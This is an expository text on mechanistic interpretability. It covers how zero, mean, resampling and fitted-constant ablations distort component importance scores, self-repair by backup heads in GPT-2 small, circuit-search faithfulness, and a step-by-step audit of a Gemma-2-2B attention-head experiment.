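Later components in a transformer often partly make up for an ablated one. McGrath and co-authors named this the Hydra effect in 2023, and researchers now usually call it self-repair. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda traced part of it to layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before it enters each block. Removing a head's output usually shrinks the stream, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains.

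In GPT-2 small, three heads are mainly responsible for copying the right name on IOI. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, set all three to zero, and the score margin between the right and wrong names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads had roughly tripled their direct contribution to the margin, from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also held those eight heads at their normal outputs, the margin fell by another 0.57. Removing the three heads therefore lowers the margin by 0.85 without the backups' response and by 0.28 with it, so an ordinary ablation misses about two thirds of their effect.

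Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, measured a similar shortfall in a new model trained on the GPT-2 small design. A token's raw score is almost entirely a sum of contributions from MLP neurons and attention channels, so removing some of them should lower the score by their combined contribution. Removing the 4, 16 or 64 largest lowered it by only 42% to 50% of that amount. In GPT-2, the same ratio was negative. Raw scores are unreliable for this comparison because removing components also changes the final rescaling, which shifts every token's score. Oskin recommends measuring the margin between the predicted token and its closest rival instead, since a shift common to all tokens cancels out.

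A score reduced by self-repair is too low for a researcher who wants to know what the component does in a normal run, but not for one who asks how well the model could do without it. The same was true of the backup in the two-answer network.

### Finding hidden backups

The same network shows why single ablations miss such components. Mean-ablating component A alone gives a gap of zero because the network switches to its backup, B, whenever A is close to 5. Mean-ablating B alone also gives zero, because the network normally doesn't use B. Ablating both gives a gap of 0.50 nats.

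A component that the network never uses would also score zero on its own. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same single-ablation effect, so no score computed from these can tell them apart. Their method, conditional co-ablation, ablates each candidate twice:

1. Ablate the candidate in the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
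2. Ablate the primary components, here the three name-copying heads, and record the new output.
3. Ablate the candidate as well and measure how much the output changes from step 2.
4. Subtract the first change from the second. A large positive result marks a likely backup.

They measure a change by its variance across tokens, weighting each token by the probability the model normally gives it. For small changes, this variance is about twice the KL divergence. In the two-answer network, B's KL gap grows from 0 to 0.50 nats once A is ablated, while an unused component's gap stays at 0.

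On IOI, they ranked the 141 other heads and checked whether the eight known backups came out on top. They repeated this with four replacement rules. The scores are AUROCs:

| Ranking | Zero | Mean | Resample | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | 0.603 | 0.753 | 0.691 | 0.699 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 | 0.974 | 0.961 | 0.963 |

The method depends much less on the replacement than single ablation does, though this wasn't guaranteed. In the two-answer network, setting A to zero doesn't switch on the backup because zero is too far from 5, so B's score would stay at zero.

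For resampling and noise, Gong and colleagues drew one value per head and kept it for the whole comparison. All four rules therefore replace a head with a fixed value, so they differ less than you would expect from the column names. The test didn't include fitted constants or ordinary resampling, which uses a new donor for each prompt.

Two controls support the result. Ablating sets of three other heads that did similar damage recovered the backups with an AUROC of only 0.40, so the method doesn't respond to just any disturbance of that size. Holding the normalization fixed raised the AUROC under zero ablation from 0.941 to 0.983, so rescaling didn't produce the high score. But only 8 of the 141 heads are backups, so an AUROC of 0.941 doesn't mean that most of the top-ranked heads are backups. Under zero ablation, the top eight included only four.

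The evidence outside this circuit is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared the ranking with each head's actual contribution to the repair in 12 tests of four mechanisms. The correlation was positive in 11 of them but averaged only 0.12. The method also needs a list of primary components, so it can only complete a circuit that is already partly known.

### Cancellation in large ablations

To test whether a circuit is enough for a behaviour, researchers usually keep its connections and replace all the others. Keeping 1,000 connections in GPT-2 small means replacing about 31,000. The joint damage can differ greatly from the sum of the separate effects, as with the groups of MambaVision blocks.

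Another made-up example shows how errors from the replacement value can build up or cancel. A linear network sums the outputs of ten components, which vary independently with a variance of 1. If every component's output averages 5, mean ablation of one component gives a squared error of 1, and zero ablation gives 1 + 5² = 26. For all ten components, the errors are 10 and 10 + 50² = 2,510. The error from lost information grows in proportion to the number of ablated components, but the error from missing averages grows with the square of that number.

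Now suppose that five of the averages are 5 and the other five are −5. The squared errors become:

| Components kept | Mean ablation of the rest | Zero ablation of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| One with average 5 | 9 | 34 |
| One with average 5 and one with average −5 | 8 | 8 |

Under zero ablation, keeping one component is worse than keeping none, because the averages of the deleted components no longer cancel. A search for the best circuit would therefore favour pairs whose averages have opposite signs, because keeping them leaves a set of deletions that cancel. It would do so even though all ten components carry the same amount of information.

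Something similar may happen in real models. When Oskin enlarged a kept set from a median of 434 components to 720, the model preserved fewer of its predictions, although the larger set contained the smaller one.

### Li and Janson's circuits

Li and Janson searched for circuits under four kinds of ablation. Their algorithm learns the probability of keeping each connection. During training, it sometimes mixes a connection's normal value with its replacement in random proportions and updates the probability based on how this affects the loss. For optimal ablation, it fits the replacement constants at the same time, because the best constants depend on which connections the circuit keeps.

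On IOI, the best circuit of 1,000 connections found under optimal ablation had a KL loss 32% lower than the best under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than the best under mean ablation and 88% lower than the best under resampling.

Li and Janson also scored the circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% lower loss than the hand-found circuit on IOI, and 42% lower loss on the task about years. Under the other ablations, the search found smaller circuits with 84% to 85% lower loss on IOI and 70% to 84% lower loss on the other task. Li and Janson argue that the hand-found circuits probably contain the important components, since they came from a thorough study of the model. On this view, the circuits score badly under the other ablations because the values that replace the ablated components disrupt the circuits'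 computation.

Some of this advantage follows from the definition, since no total ablation of the same components can have a lower loss than replacing them with the best constants. That guarantee doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, so the 32% advantage over it is more informative.

The rival explanation is that the fitted constants produce some of the performance credited to the circuit. If the search fits a constant for every component at 12 token positions, it adjusts about 221,000 numbers. It also refits them for each circuit, which could make a mediocre circuit look nearly as good as the best one, and so make the hand-found circuits seem near-optimal. The constants could also switch on backups, as the constant 5 did in the two-answer network.

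Li and Janson's test on random sets of connections showed that the constants can't make every circuit perform well. But a random set is easy to reject, so a harder test would be to remove one head known to matter from the hand-found circuit, refit the constants, and measure how much of the lost performance they restore. Until someone does this, spoofing remains a good explanation for much of the difference from resampling, but the near-optimality of the hand-found circuits is weak evidence for that explanation.

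### Optimal ablation in the MIB benchmark

Fitted constants did no better than means in the earlier benchmark results for IOI in GPT-2 small, but those results don't settle the question. Mueller and colleagues found similar errors for all three methods on IOI in the Qwen model: 0.16 for optimal ablation, 0.18 for mean ablation and 0.15 for counterfactual ablation. The error is the average distance between the circuit's share of the model's logit difference and 1, across circuits of many sizes.

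Mueller and colleagues fitted the constants separately from the circuit and chose them to minimize the task loss rather than the distance from the model's own output. The constants may therefore move the circuit's output toward the correct answer rather than toward the model's answer. They found that optimal constants help little when added to an existing gradient-based search, but they didn't test Li and Janson's method, which fits the constants and the circuit jointly.

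The benchmark also shows that effects measured one connection at a time can be a poor guide to a whole circuit. Exact counterfactual ablation of each connection gave an error of 0.02 on GPT-2 small but 0.49 on Qwen, where a faster approximation gave an error of 0.15. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for the exact method because it is slow, which may explain part of the difference. They also point out that the effect of ablating one connection may not predict what happens when many are ablated together.

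### Circuits and the model's mistakes

The hand-found IOI circuit with optimal constants misses most of GPT-2 small's rare mistakes, as an earlier section described. Zhang and colleagues also tested circuits from three search methods. The table gives the percentage of the model's wrong answers that each circuit reproduced, with the percentage for right answers in brackets:

| Circuit | Optimal | Mean | Resample |
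|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand, 26 heads | 10.0 (100.0) | 15.2 (99.5) | 40.6 (91.2) |
| Conmy and colleagues' search, 402 connections | 8.1 (99.7) | 11.8 (97.3) | 24.8 (91.5) |
| Gradient-based search, 6,498 connections | 44.0 (99.8) | 41.7 (99.1) | 51.4 (97.8) |
| Learned mask, 256 to 268 connections | 15.2 (99.2) | 11.4 (98.3) | 17.6 (93.7) |

Optimal constants reproduced the model's right answers best in every circuit, but they failed to reproduce most of its mistakes. Resampling reproduced more of the mistakes, but this doesn't make it more faithful. With only two names to choose from, a replacement that often pushes the circuit towards the wrong name will match some of the model's mistakes by accident. Resampling's lower figures for right answers suggest that it often pushes the circuit this way.

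Most of the mistakes that the hand-found circuit fails to reproduce seem to depend on information that ablation removed. Zhang and colleagues extended the circuit with 63 additions, restoring selected heads at selected token positions, and kept mean ablation for the rest. On new prompts, the share of mistakes reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on right answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random extensions with the same structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of the mistakes. In some cases, the object in the sentence affected the heads that turn attention away from the repeated name. Replacing the object with "snack" in the information the added heads supplied restored the right answer on 107 of 137 prompts.

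This information varies from prompt to prompt, so no constant could have supplied it. Optimal ablation is meant to expose this kind of loss, but the loss did not show up in the average KL divergence because the mistakes are so rare.

A similar pattern appears on a second task, in which a small model fills in the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. With a circuit from the gradient-based search, optimal constants reproduced 90% of the model's right answers and 60% of its mistakes, compared with 66% and 69% for means. The constants may have helped only on right answers because the model got about two thirds of the prompts in the fitting data right.

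### Zero ablation can remove the opposition

Oskin's results show how much the replacement can matter when a test keeps only a few components. The model has 46,080 MLP neurons and attention channels. For a typical prediction, the 53 with the largest contributions add up to 90% of the net score of the predicted token. Oskin removed such a set in one test, and in another kept it and replaced the rest:

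| Test | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction changes when the set is removed | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| Prediction survives when only the set is kept | 33% | 5% | 3% |

The choice of replacement hardly matters in the first test, where most of the network stays intact. In the second test, zero ablation preserves eleven times as many predictions as resampling. Oskin attributes this difference to cancellation. In this model, the contributions that lower the predicted token's score are typically 20 times as large as the net score. Zero ablation removes these contributions along with everything else, so the token's score can end up higher than in the intact model.

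Li and Janson's reasoning would lead to the opposite conclusion, that zero ablation comes closest to measuring the lost information here and that the lower survival rates under mean and resampling ablation reflect spoofing. Oskin measures harm by whether the top token stays the same, while Li and Janson use the KL divergence from the full model's output.

Suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. An ablation that changes them to 0.99, 0.005 and 0.005 preserves the top token, but its KL gap is 2.1 nats. Another ablation that changes them to 0.3, 0.35 and 0.35 loses the top token, with a gap of only 0.02 nats. Deleting components that oppose the top token can therefore look harmless by Oskin's measure and very damaging by Li and Janson's. Without the KL gaps for Oskin's circuits, we can't tell how much of the 30-point difference arises because zero ablation makes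 the circuit look better than it is, and how much arises because the other replacements give it misleading inputs.

Oskin also searched for the smallest set of components that could produce the prediction with everything else at that position set to zero. The typical set had eight components, while random sets of eight never worked. Replacing the rest with a linear prediction of each layer's usual output gave sets of similar size, with 18 components compared with 16 when the same search used zeros. This is good evidence that small sufficient sets don't depend on using zero specifically. But the linear prediction uses the current input, so it isn't a total ablation, and under either replacement a search can find sets that rely on cancellation.

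The sets also varied with the starting point of the search. When the search succeeded from two starting points, the two sets shared no components in about a fifth of cases. A sufficient set may therefore be only one of several that can produce the answer, so passing the test doesn't show that the model normally relies on it.

### Scores that prefer the worse circuit

Researchers often choose between candidate circuits by their KL loss. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this picks the better one. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size and defined the better circuit as the one that more often gave the model's own answer on new prompts. (On the task about years, they counted valid completions instead.) KL loss misranks a pair if the worse circuit has the lower loss.

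Across circuits found by four search methods on four language-model tasks, ranking by KL loss put 18.0% of pairs in the wrong order under resampling, 27.6% under mean ablation and 41.2% under zero ablation. In small models built to contain known circuits, the rates were 8.7%, 12.0% and 28.9%.

These figures favour resampling by design, because Geng and colleagues also used resampling to decide which circuit was better. The rates for means and zeros are higher partly because different replacements favour different circuits. The order of the three methods also varies. When Geng and colleagues compared the hand-found IOI circuit with altered versions of it, the misranking rate was 33.9% with means but 3.9% with zeros and 4.4% with resampling.

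Many of the misrankings under resampling are also small. On the language-model tasks, the preferred circuit was worse by an average of 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points, depending on the search method, and each test used only 100 prompts, with three donors per prompt. Sampling error could explain some of these misrankings, but not the result on altered circuits for the task about years, where zero ablation misranked 53.4% of pairs and the preferred circuit was worse by an average of 25.5 points.

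Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to the altered values that the kept components receive. They selected 100 misrankings that also held on new prompts. For each one, they restored some of the excluded connections to their normal values, trying up to 50 subsets. This corrected the ranking in 96 cases. In 60 of them, restoring about 5% of the places where excluded connections enter the circuit was enough.

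The choice between two circuits can therefore depend on a few replaced values. Those values may not have been misleading, though, because restoring a normal value also returns the information that the ablation removed. Fitting constants at the same places would help separate the two explanations, since constants can reduce spoofing without returning information about the prompt.

### The dispute over weight-sparse circuits

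The same uncertainty affects *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), an ambitious attempt to make circuits readable. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero, up to 999 in 1,000. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15 with everything else set to its average over the training text. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. One circuit, which chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark, has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

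Gao and colleagues also showed that ablating the circuits' nodes badly damages performance, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient. But the search optimizes for low loss on the task, not agreement with the model's own output. Nothing in that objective favors keeping a component that causes mistakes, and the low loss may come partly from averages that happen to cancel. In the critical post discussed earlier, a similar search even produced a circuit for a nonsense task. Gao and colleagues call mean ablation an imperfect measure of faithfulness and say that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing, the resampling test of Chan and colleagues.

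Gao and colleagues' best evidence is a successful prediction about the intact model. One circuit counts open brackets by averaging a signal over the preceding text, so a long list should weaken the signal and cause errors. The intact model did fail on long nested lists, and an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment could also cause errors. Because this test ablated nothing, replacement values can't explain why the prediction succeeded. But Gao and colleagues studied only three tasks in this detail, chosen because their circuits looked simple, so the result is weak evidence about the other 17.

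A stricter test, which ablates subsets of the excluded components as well as all of them at once, could expose circuits that depend on cancellation. If the excluded components don't matter, the output should stay the same in every case. In the ten-component example, the circuit keeps one component of each sign. Setting the other eight to zero gives an error of 8, but setting only the four with positive averages to zero raises it to 404. The researcher can choose subsets at random or search for the most damaging one. An unrestricted search could also break a sound circuit by picking a different subset for each prompt to exploit meaningless variation, so the search should use the same subset for a whole batch of prompts.

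## Auditing one importance score from start to finish

An experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, makes a useful case for an audit because its conclusion changed with the replacement value. An independent researcher trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after layer 12 and looked for features that respond to repetition. The test sequences had the form A B … A, where the next token should be B. Feature F15289 was much more active on them than on matched controls. The researcher then ablated layer 12's attention heads one at a time and recorded how the feature's average activation changed:

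| Head | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0 | +14% |

Replacing each head's output with zeros made head 3 seem to drive the feature. When the researcher used each head's mean output instead, ablating any single head did not lower the feature's activation, and the researcher dropped a half-written account of a one-head circuit. The proposed explanation was that no head had output exactly zero during training, so the network reacted unpredictably to the zeros.

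One person ran this experiment on one layer of one model, with synthetic sequences and no resampling, and the effect sizes come from a single training run of the autoencoder. It can't show how often zero ablation and mean ablation give different results, but it raises most of the questions an auditor has to ask.

### Checking the code and the measure

An auditor should first check that the code changed the chosen head and nothing else. The researcher published a short example of the mean ablation, which attaches to the whole attention block and then selects one head from its output. In standard implementations, that output already combines the heads and has no separate entry for each one, so the example would stop with an error. The experiment presumably used different code, but readers can't confirm from the example that the experiment ablated a single head.

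Huang guards against such mistakes with automatic tests on a small model. The tests check that the ablation zeros only the chosen head's numbers before the mixing step, and that removing the ablation restores the normal output exactly. If code fails these tests, its scores aren't evidence about either lost information or the replacement value.

The performance measure must also be able to drop when an ablation harms the model. GPT-2 small scored 0.0% on Huang's addition task, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. It scored 99.5% on copying, where an ablation could greatly reduce the model's confidence without changing any answers. In both cases, the log-probability of the right answer can still fall.

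Gemma's accuracy on the A B … A sequences was about 58%, which leaves plenty of room for it to change. But the score under audit measures the activation of one feature, F15289, not copying accuracy. Head 6 affects accuracy more than any other head in the layer, yet zeroing it lowers the feature's activation by only 12%. Ablating the five features that respond most to repetition lowers accuracy by only 2.6 percentage points. Even a sound score for head 3 would therefore measure the head's effect on the feature and be very weak evidence of its importance for copying.

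The researcher also reported that the confidence intervals for heads 3 and 6 under zero ablation didn't overlap. These intervals describe only sampling error, so more sequences would narrow them without bringing the zero-ablation and mean-ablation results closer together.

### Why zero and the mean disagree

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, divides a head's output into an average and a deviation that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both, and mean ablation removes only the deviation.

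The difference matters a great deal here because the score is a signed average. Suppose the steps between the head and the feature are linear, so that the head adds w·A(x) to the feature's activation. Replacing A(x) with its average μ over the same sequences then changes the average activation by

E[w·(μ − A(x))] = 0

however strongly the head drives the feature. For example, suppose the activation averages 100 and the head supplies 47 of it on half the sequences and 67 on the other half. Zero ablation lowers the average by 57%. Mean ablation raises the activation by 10 on half the sequences and lowers it by 10 on the rest, so the average doesn't change.

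The real results for head 3, −57% and +7%, are close to this pattern. Only layer 12's normalization and MLP block lie between the head and the feature, and the results can be explained without an unusual reaction from either. The results are therefore weak evidence for the researcher's explanation. Averaging the absolute change on each sequence would have avoided the cancellation and given 10 in the example.

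Mean ablation can still lower a feature's average activation in this experiment. When the researcher ablated head 6, the average for another feature, F14740, fell by about 30% whether the head's output was replaced with zeros or with its mean. This could happen if F14740 is inactive on many sequences, because its activation can't fall below zero there, so the rises and falls no longer cancel. It could also happen if the researcher averaged the head's output over all token positions, since that mean may differ from the head's usual output at the repeated token.

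The 57% has two possible sources. Head 3 may add the same amount to the feature on any text, in which case it carries no information about repetition and zero ablation only removes an offset. Or it may add that amount only when a token has appeared before. Every test sequence contains a repetition, so mean ablation using an average taken at the repeated token would leave this signal in place and fail to measure its importance.

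To separate the two explanations, the researcher could do one more run, replacing head 3's output with its average at the same position in sequences without a repetition. If the head supplies a fixed offset, F15289 should stay near its normal level. If the head signals repetition, the feature should lose most of the 57%.

Zero ablation and mean ablation sometimes give similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for school mathematics. Performance dropped by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means, a difference smaller than the variation between samples of questions. Ablating five random heads lowered it by 6.0%. Here, removing the heads' average output seems to account for little of the damage.

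*Thinking Sparks!* prefers zero ablation because mean ablation hardly distinguished the heads linked to reasoning from a comparison set. Mean-ablating either group lowered performance from about 60 to about 50. But clearer separation doesn't make zero ablation more accurate, because the extra difference could come from the heads' average outputs.

### Reading the outputs

Three further tests take little enough compute to run on any score that matters. They are based mostly on reasoning from Li and Janson's definitions, and only gradual blending closely resembles published experiments.

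The easiest check is to read the ablated network's predictions one input at a time. If the ablation only removed information, the network should spread its probability over the answers that the rest of the input allows. If the replacement carries a false signal, the network should put high probability on an answer that fits a different input. Conflicting signals may produce an answer that fits no input.

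The small networks from earlier sections behave this way. In the two-answer network, where component A outputs 4 or 6, mean ablation produces an uncertain answer and zero ablation produces a near-certain "no". In the three-answer network, mean ablation produces "other", an answer that no real input produces.

On indirect object identification (IOI), an auditor can split the KL gap into two parts. Suppose the normal output puts all its probability on the two names in the sentence, and let q be the ablated output. Then

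gap = −ln q(either name) + KL divergence between the two names

where the second term compares the names' probabilities after rescaling them to add up to 1. The first part measures the probability that has moved to other words, and the second measures confusion between the names. Three made-up ablations of an output of 0.9 and 0.1 show the difference:

| Right name | Other name | Other words | Moved to other words (nats) | Confusion between names (nats) |
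|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 1.76 |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |

The first output is uncertain, and the second is confidently wrong. In the third, the right name is still nine times as likely as the wrong one, but half the probability is now on words that don't fit. With a resampled value, those words may include the name from the donor prompt, which is also worth checking.

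Averaging the predictions before examining them can hide a false signal. In the two-answer network, resampling gives confident answers in both directions, which average to 0.5 and look like a hedge. A hedge can also look confident, because if 90% of inputs call for "yes", a network without A's information should still strongly favour "yes".

In open text, an uncertain model rarely splits its probability evenly between words. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that uncertain models shift their predictions towards general word frequencies. An auditor could mistake this shift towards common words for a sign of conflicting signals.

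Stolfo and colleagues also studied neurons that change a model's confidence but have little effect on its top answer. These neurons write mainly in directions that the output step almost ignores, but they enlarge the residual stream, so the final normalization shrinks every token's raw score. Ablating such a neuron changes the model's confidence, even though the neuron may carry no information about which token comes next. To check for this effect, the auditor can repeat the ablation with the final normalization scale fixed at its value before the ablation, as Stolfo and colleagues did. If most of the damage disappears, the change of scale caused that part of it.

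For Gemma, the researcher reported only accuracy and feature activations, so the published figures don't show whether zeroing head 3 made the predictions hedged or confidently wrong.

### Comparing many constants

Since every constant removes the same information, any difference in loss between two constants on the same inputs must come from the values themselves. An auditor can use this without searching for the best constant:

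1. Choose about 20 constants, including zero, the mean and the component's outputs on other inputs.
2. Run each constant on the same 100 inputs.
3. Compare the reported gap with the lowest gap found.
4. Measure the lowest again on fresh inputs, because the lowest of 20 noisy results tends to be too low by chance.

This takes 2,000 runs, the same as ordinary resampling on 2,000 inputs. The only difference is that the auditor reuses each donor value across a set of inputs and can therefore see which values harm the model's performance.

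In the two-answer network, trying the constants 0, 4, 5 and 6 would be enough to show that at least 6.81 of the 7.31 nats under zero ablation come from the choice of zero.

A narrow spread is less informative, because all the constants may be bad. A component's output is a long list of numbers, so 20 guesses may all be far from the best constant. On IOI, Li and Janson's average gap was only 1.4 times as large for zero as for the mean, but it was almost 12 times as large for the mean as for fitted constants. An auditor who tried only zero and the mean would have found that they roughly agreed and missed most of the excess.

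A very low gap from a single constant can instead understate the component's importance, because that constant may have switched on a replacement for it, as 5 does in the network with a backup.

For head 3, the auditor could take half the constants from sequences with a repetition and half from sequences without one. If the constants from repeated sequences keep F15289 active and the others lower it, the head signals repetition. If both groups keep it active and only a constant of zero lowers it, the head probably supplies an offset.

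### Blending in the replacement

The last test introduces the replacement in stages. For a constant c and a share t between 0 and 1, the component's output becomes

(1 − t)·A(x) + t·c

For any t below 1, the blended value (1 − t)·A(x) + t·c keeps all the information in A(x), because anyone who knows t and c can recover A(x) by subtracting t·c and dividing by 1 − t. A partial blend therefore does damage because the later layers' fixed weights can't correct for the change, not because information is missing in the strict sense.

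That doesn't make all early damage spoofing. A later layer may simply receive a weaker version of the right signal and respond less. It helps to compare each stage with the full gap at the best constant available. These are the gaps in the small networks, in nats:

| Network and replacement | t = 0.25 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers, mean | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
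| Two answers, zero | 0.77 | 2.88 | 5.09 | 7.31 |
| Three answers, mean | 0.02 | 0.08 | 9.47 | 9.81 |

With zeros, component A outputs 3 or 4.5 at the first stage, which still identifies the input perfectly. But the gap is already 0.77 nats, more than the 0.50 nats from using the mean, which removes the information completely. The excess must come from the values A outputs. In the three-answer network, the gap jumps after t = 0.5, when the blend gets close enough to 5 to switch on "other".

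Ahmad and colleagues ran a related experiment on true-or-false statements. They moved the neurons that carry the answer in steps from their own value to their value on a matched statement with the opposite answer, and measured the contributions of 81 later units. The contributions of 68 units changed reliably with the size of the step. Straight lines fitted at three points predicted the contributions halfway between those points with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. The responses levelled off when the neurons were moved past their value on the matched statement.

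This is good evidence that later units can respond in proportion to a change from the start. An apparent backup that switches on after an ablation may be a steady response that is also present in normal runs. But their blend isn't suitable for testing lost information, because halfway between two matched statements the neuron has the same value for both. The argument about retained information holds only if the blend leads to a constant.

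The shape of the curve also depends on the measure. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change, so it starts slowly even in a simple network, while a score margin can fall at a steady rate. Late damage also doesn't prove spoofing. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) blends the internal values of pairs of prompts and describes regions in which small changes barely affect the output, so a real signal could weaken for some time before the internal values leave such a region.

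If the path from head 3 to F15289 is linear, scaling the head down to zero in four equal steps should lower the feature's activation by about 14%, 29%, 43% and 57%. A sudden drop would suggest a threshold. The autoencoder has one, since it keeps only the 100 most active features at each token and sets the rest to zero.

### Choosing among the tests

The table adds the fitted constant for comparison:

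| Test | Lost information | Signal fitting another input | Conflicting signals | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the outputs | Hedging between plausible answers | Confident answer for another input | Answers that fit no input | None if the outputs are saved |
| Compare constants | Reported gap close to the lowest | Reported gap well above the lowest | Large differences between similar constants | About 20 runs on each of 100 inputs |
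| Blend towards a constant | Gap stays below the full gap at the best constant | Gap passes that level before full replacement | Sudden jump | Three extra runs per input |
| Fit the best constant | Most of the gap remains | Gap falls sharply | Gap falls sharply | One search per component |

These are tendencies, and a score can combine all three kinds of damage. It makes sense to read the outputs first because this takes almost no work. If the predictions are confidently wrong or unrelated to the input, or if the constants give widely different scores, a fitted constant is worth the extra computation. A size-matched null can then show whether the network is fragile at that point, and clamping can show whether the damage depends on later neurons leaving their normal ranges.

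### What to report

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices that define an ablation: how finely the researcher divides the model, the type of component, the replacement value, the token positions, whether the ablation destroys or restores a signal, and which set of components it covers. A reader needs all six to repeat a measurement. To judge it as an importance score, a reader also needs:

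- the inputs behind any average or fitted constant, and whether it is separate for each position
- the exact measure, including the order of the distributions in a KL divergence and whether positive and negative changes can cancel
- the normal score, so that readers can see how far it could move
- the spread across inputs as well as the average
- evidence that the code changed only the chosen component
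- the result with at least one other replacement, as in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*
- the gap at a fitted constant, if the claim is about lost information

The wording of the claim should match the test. For the Gemma experiment, a defensible report would be: "Setting head 3's output to zero lowered F15289's average activation by 57% on 2,000 synthetic sequences with a repeated token. Replacing the output with its average over the same sequences raised the activation by 7%. The head may signal repetition or add a fixed amount to the feature, and these two measurements don't distinguish between these possibilities."
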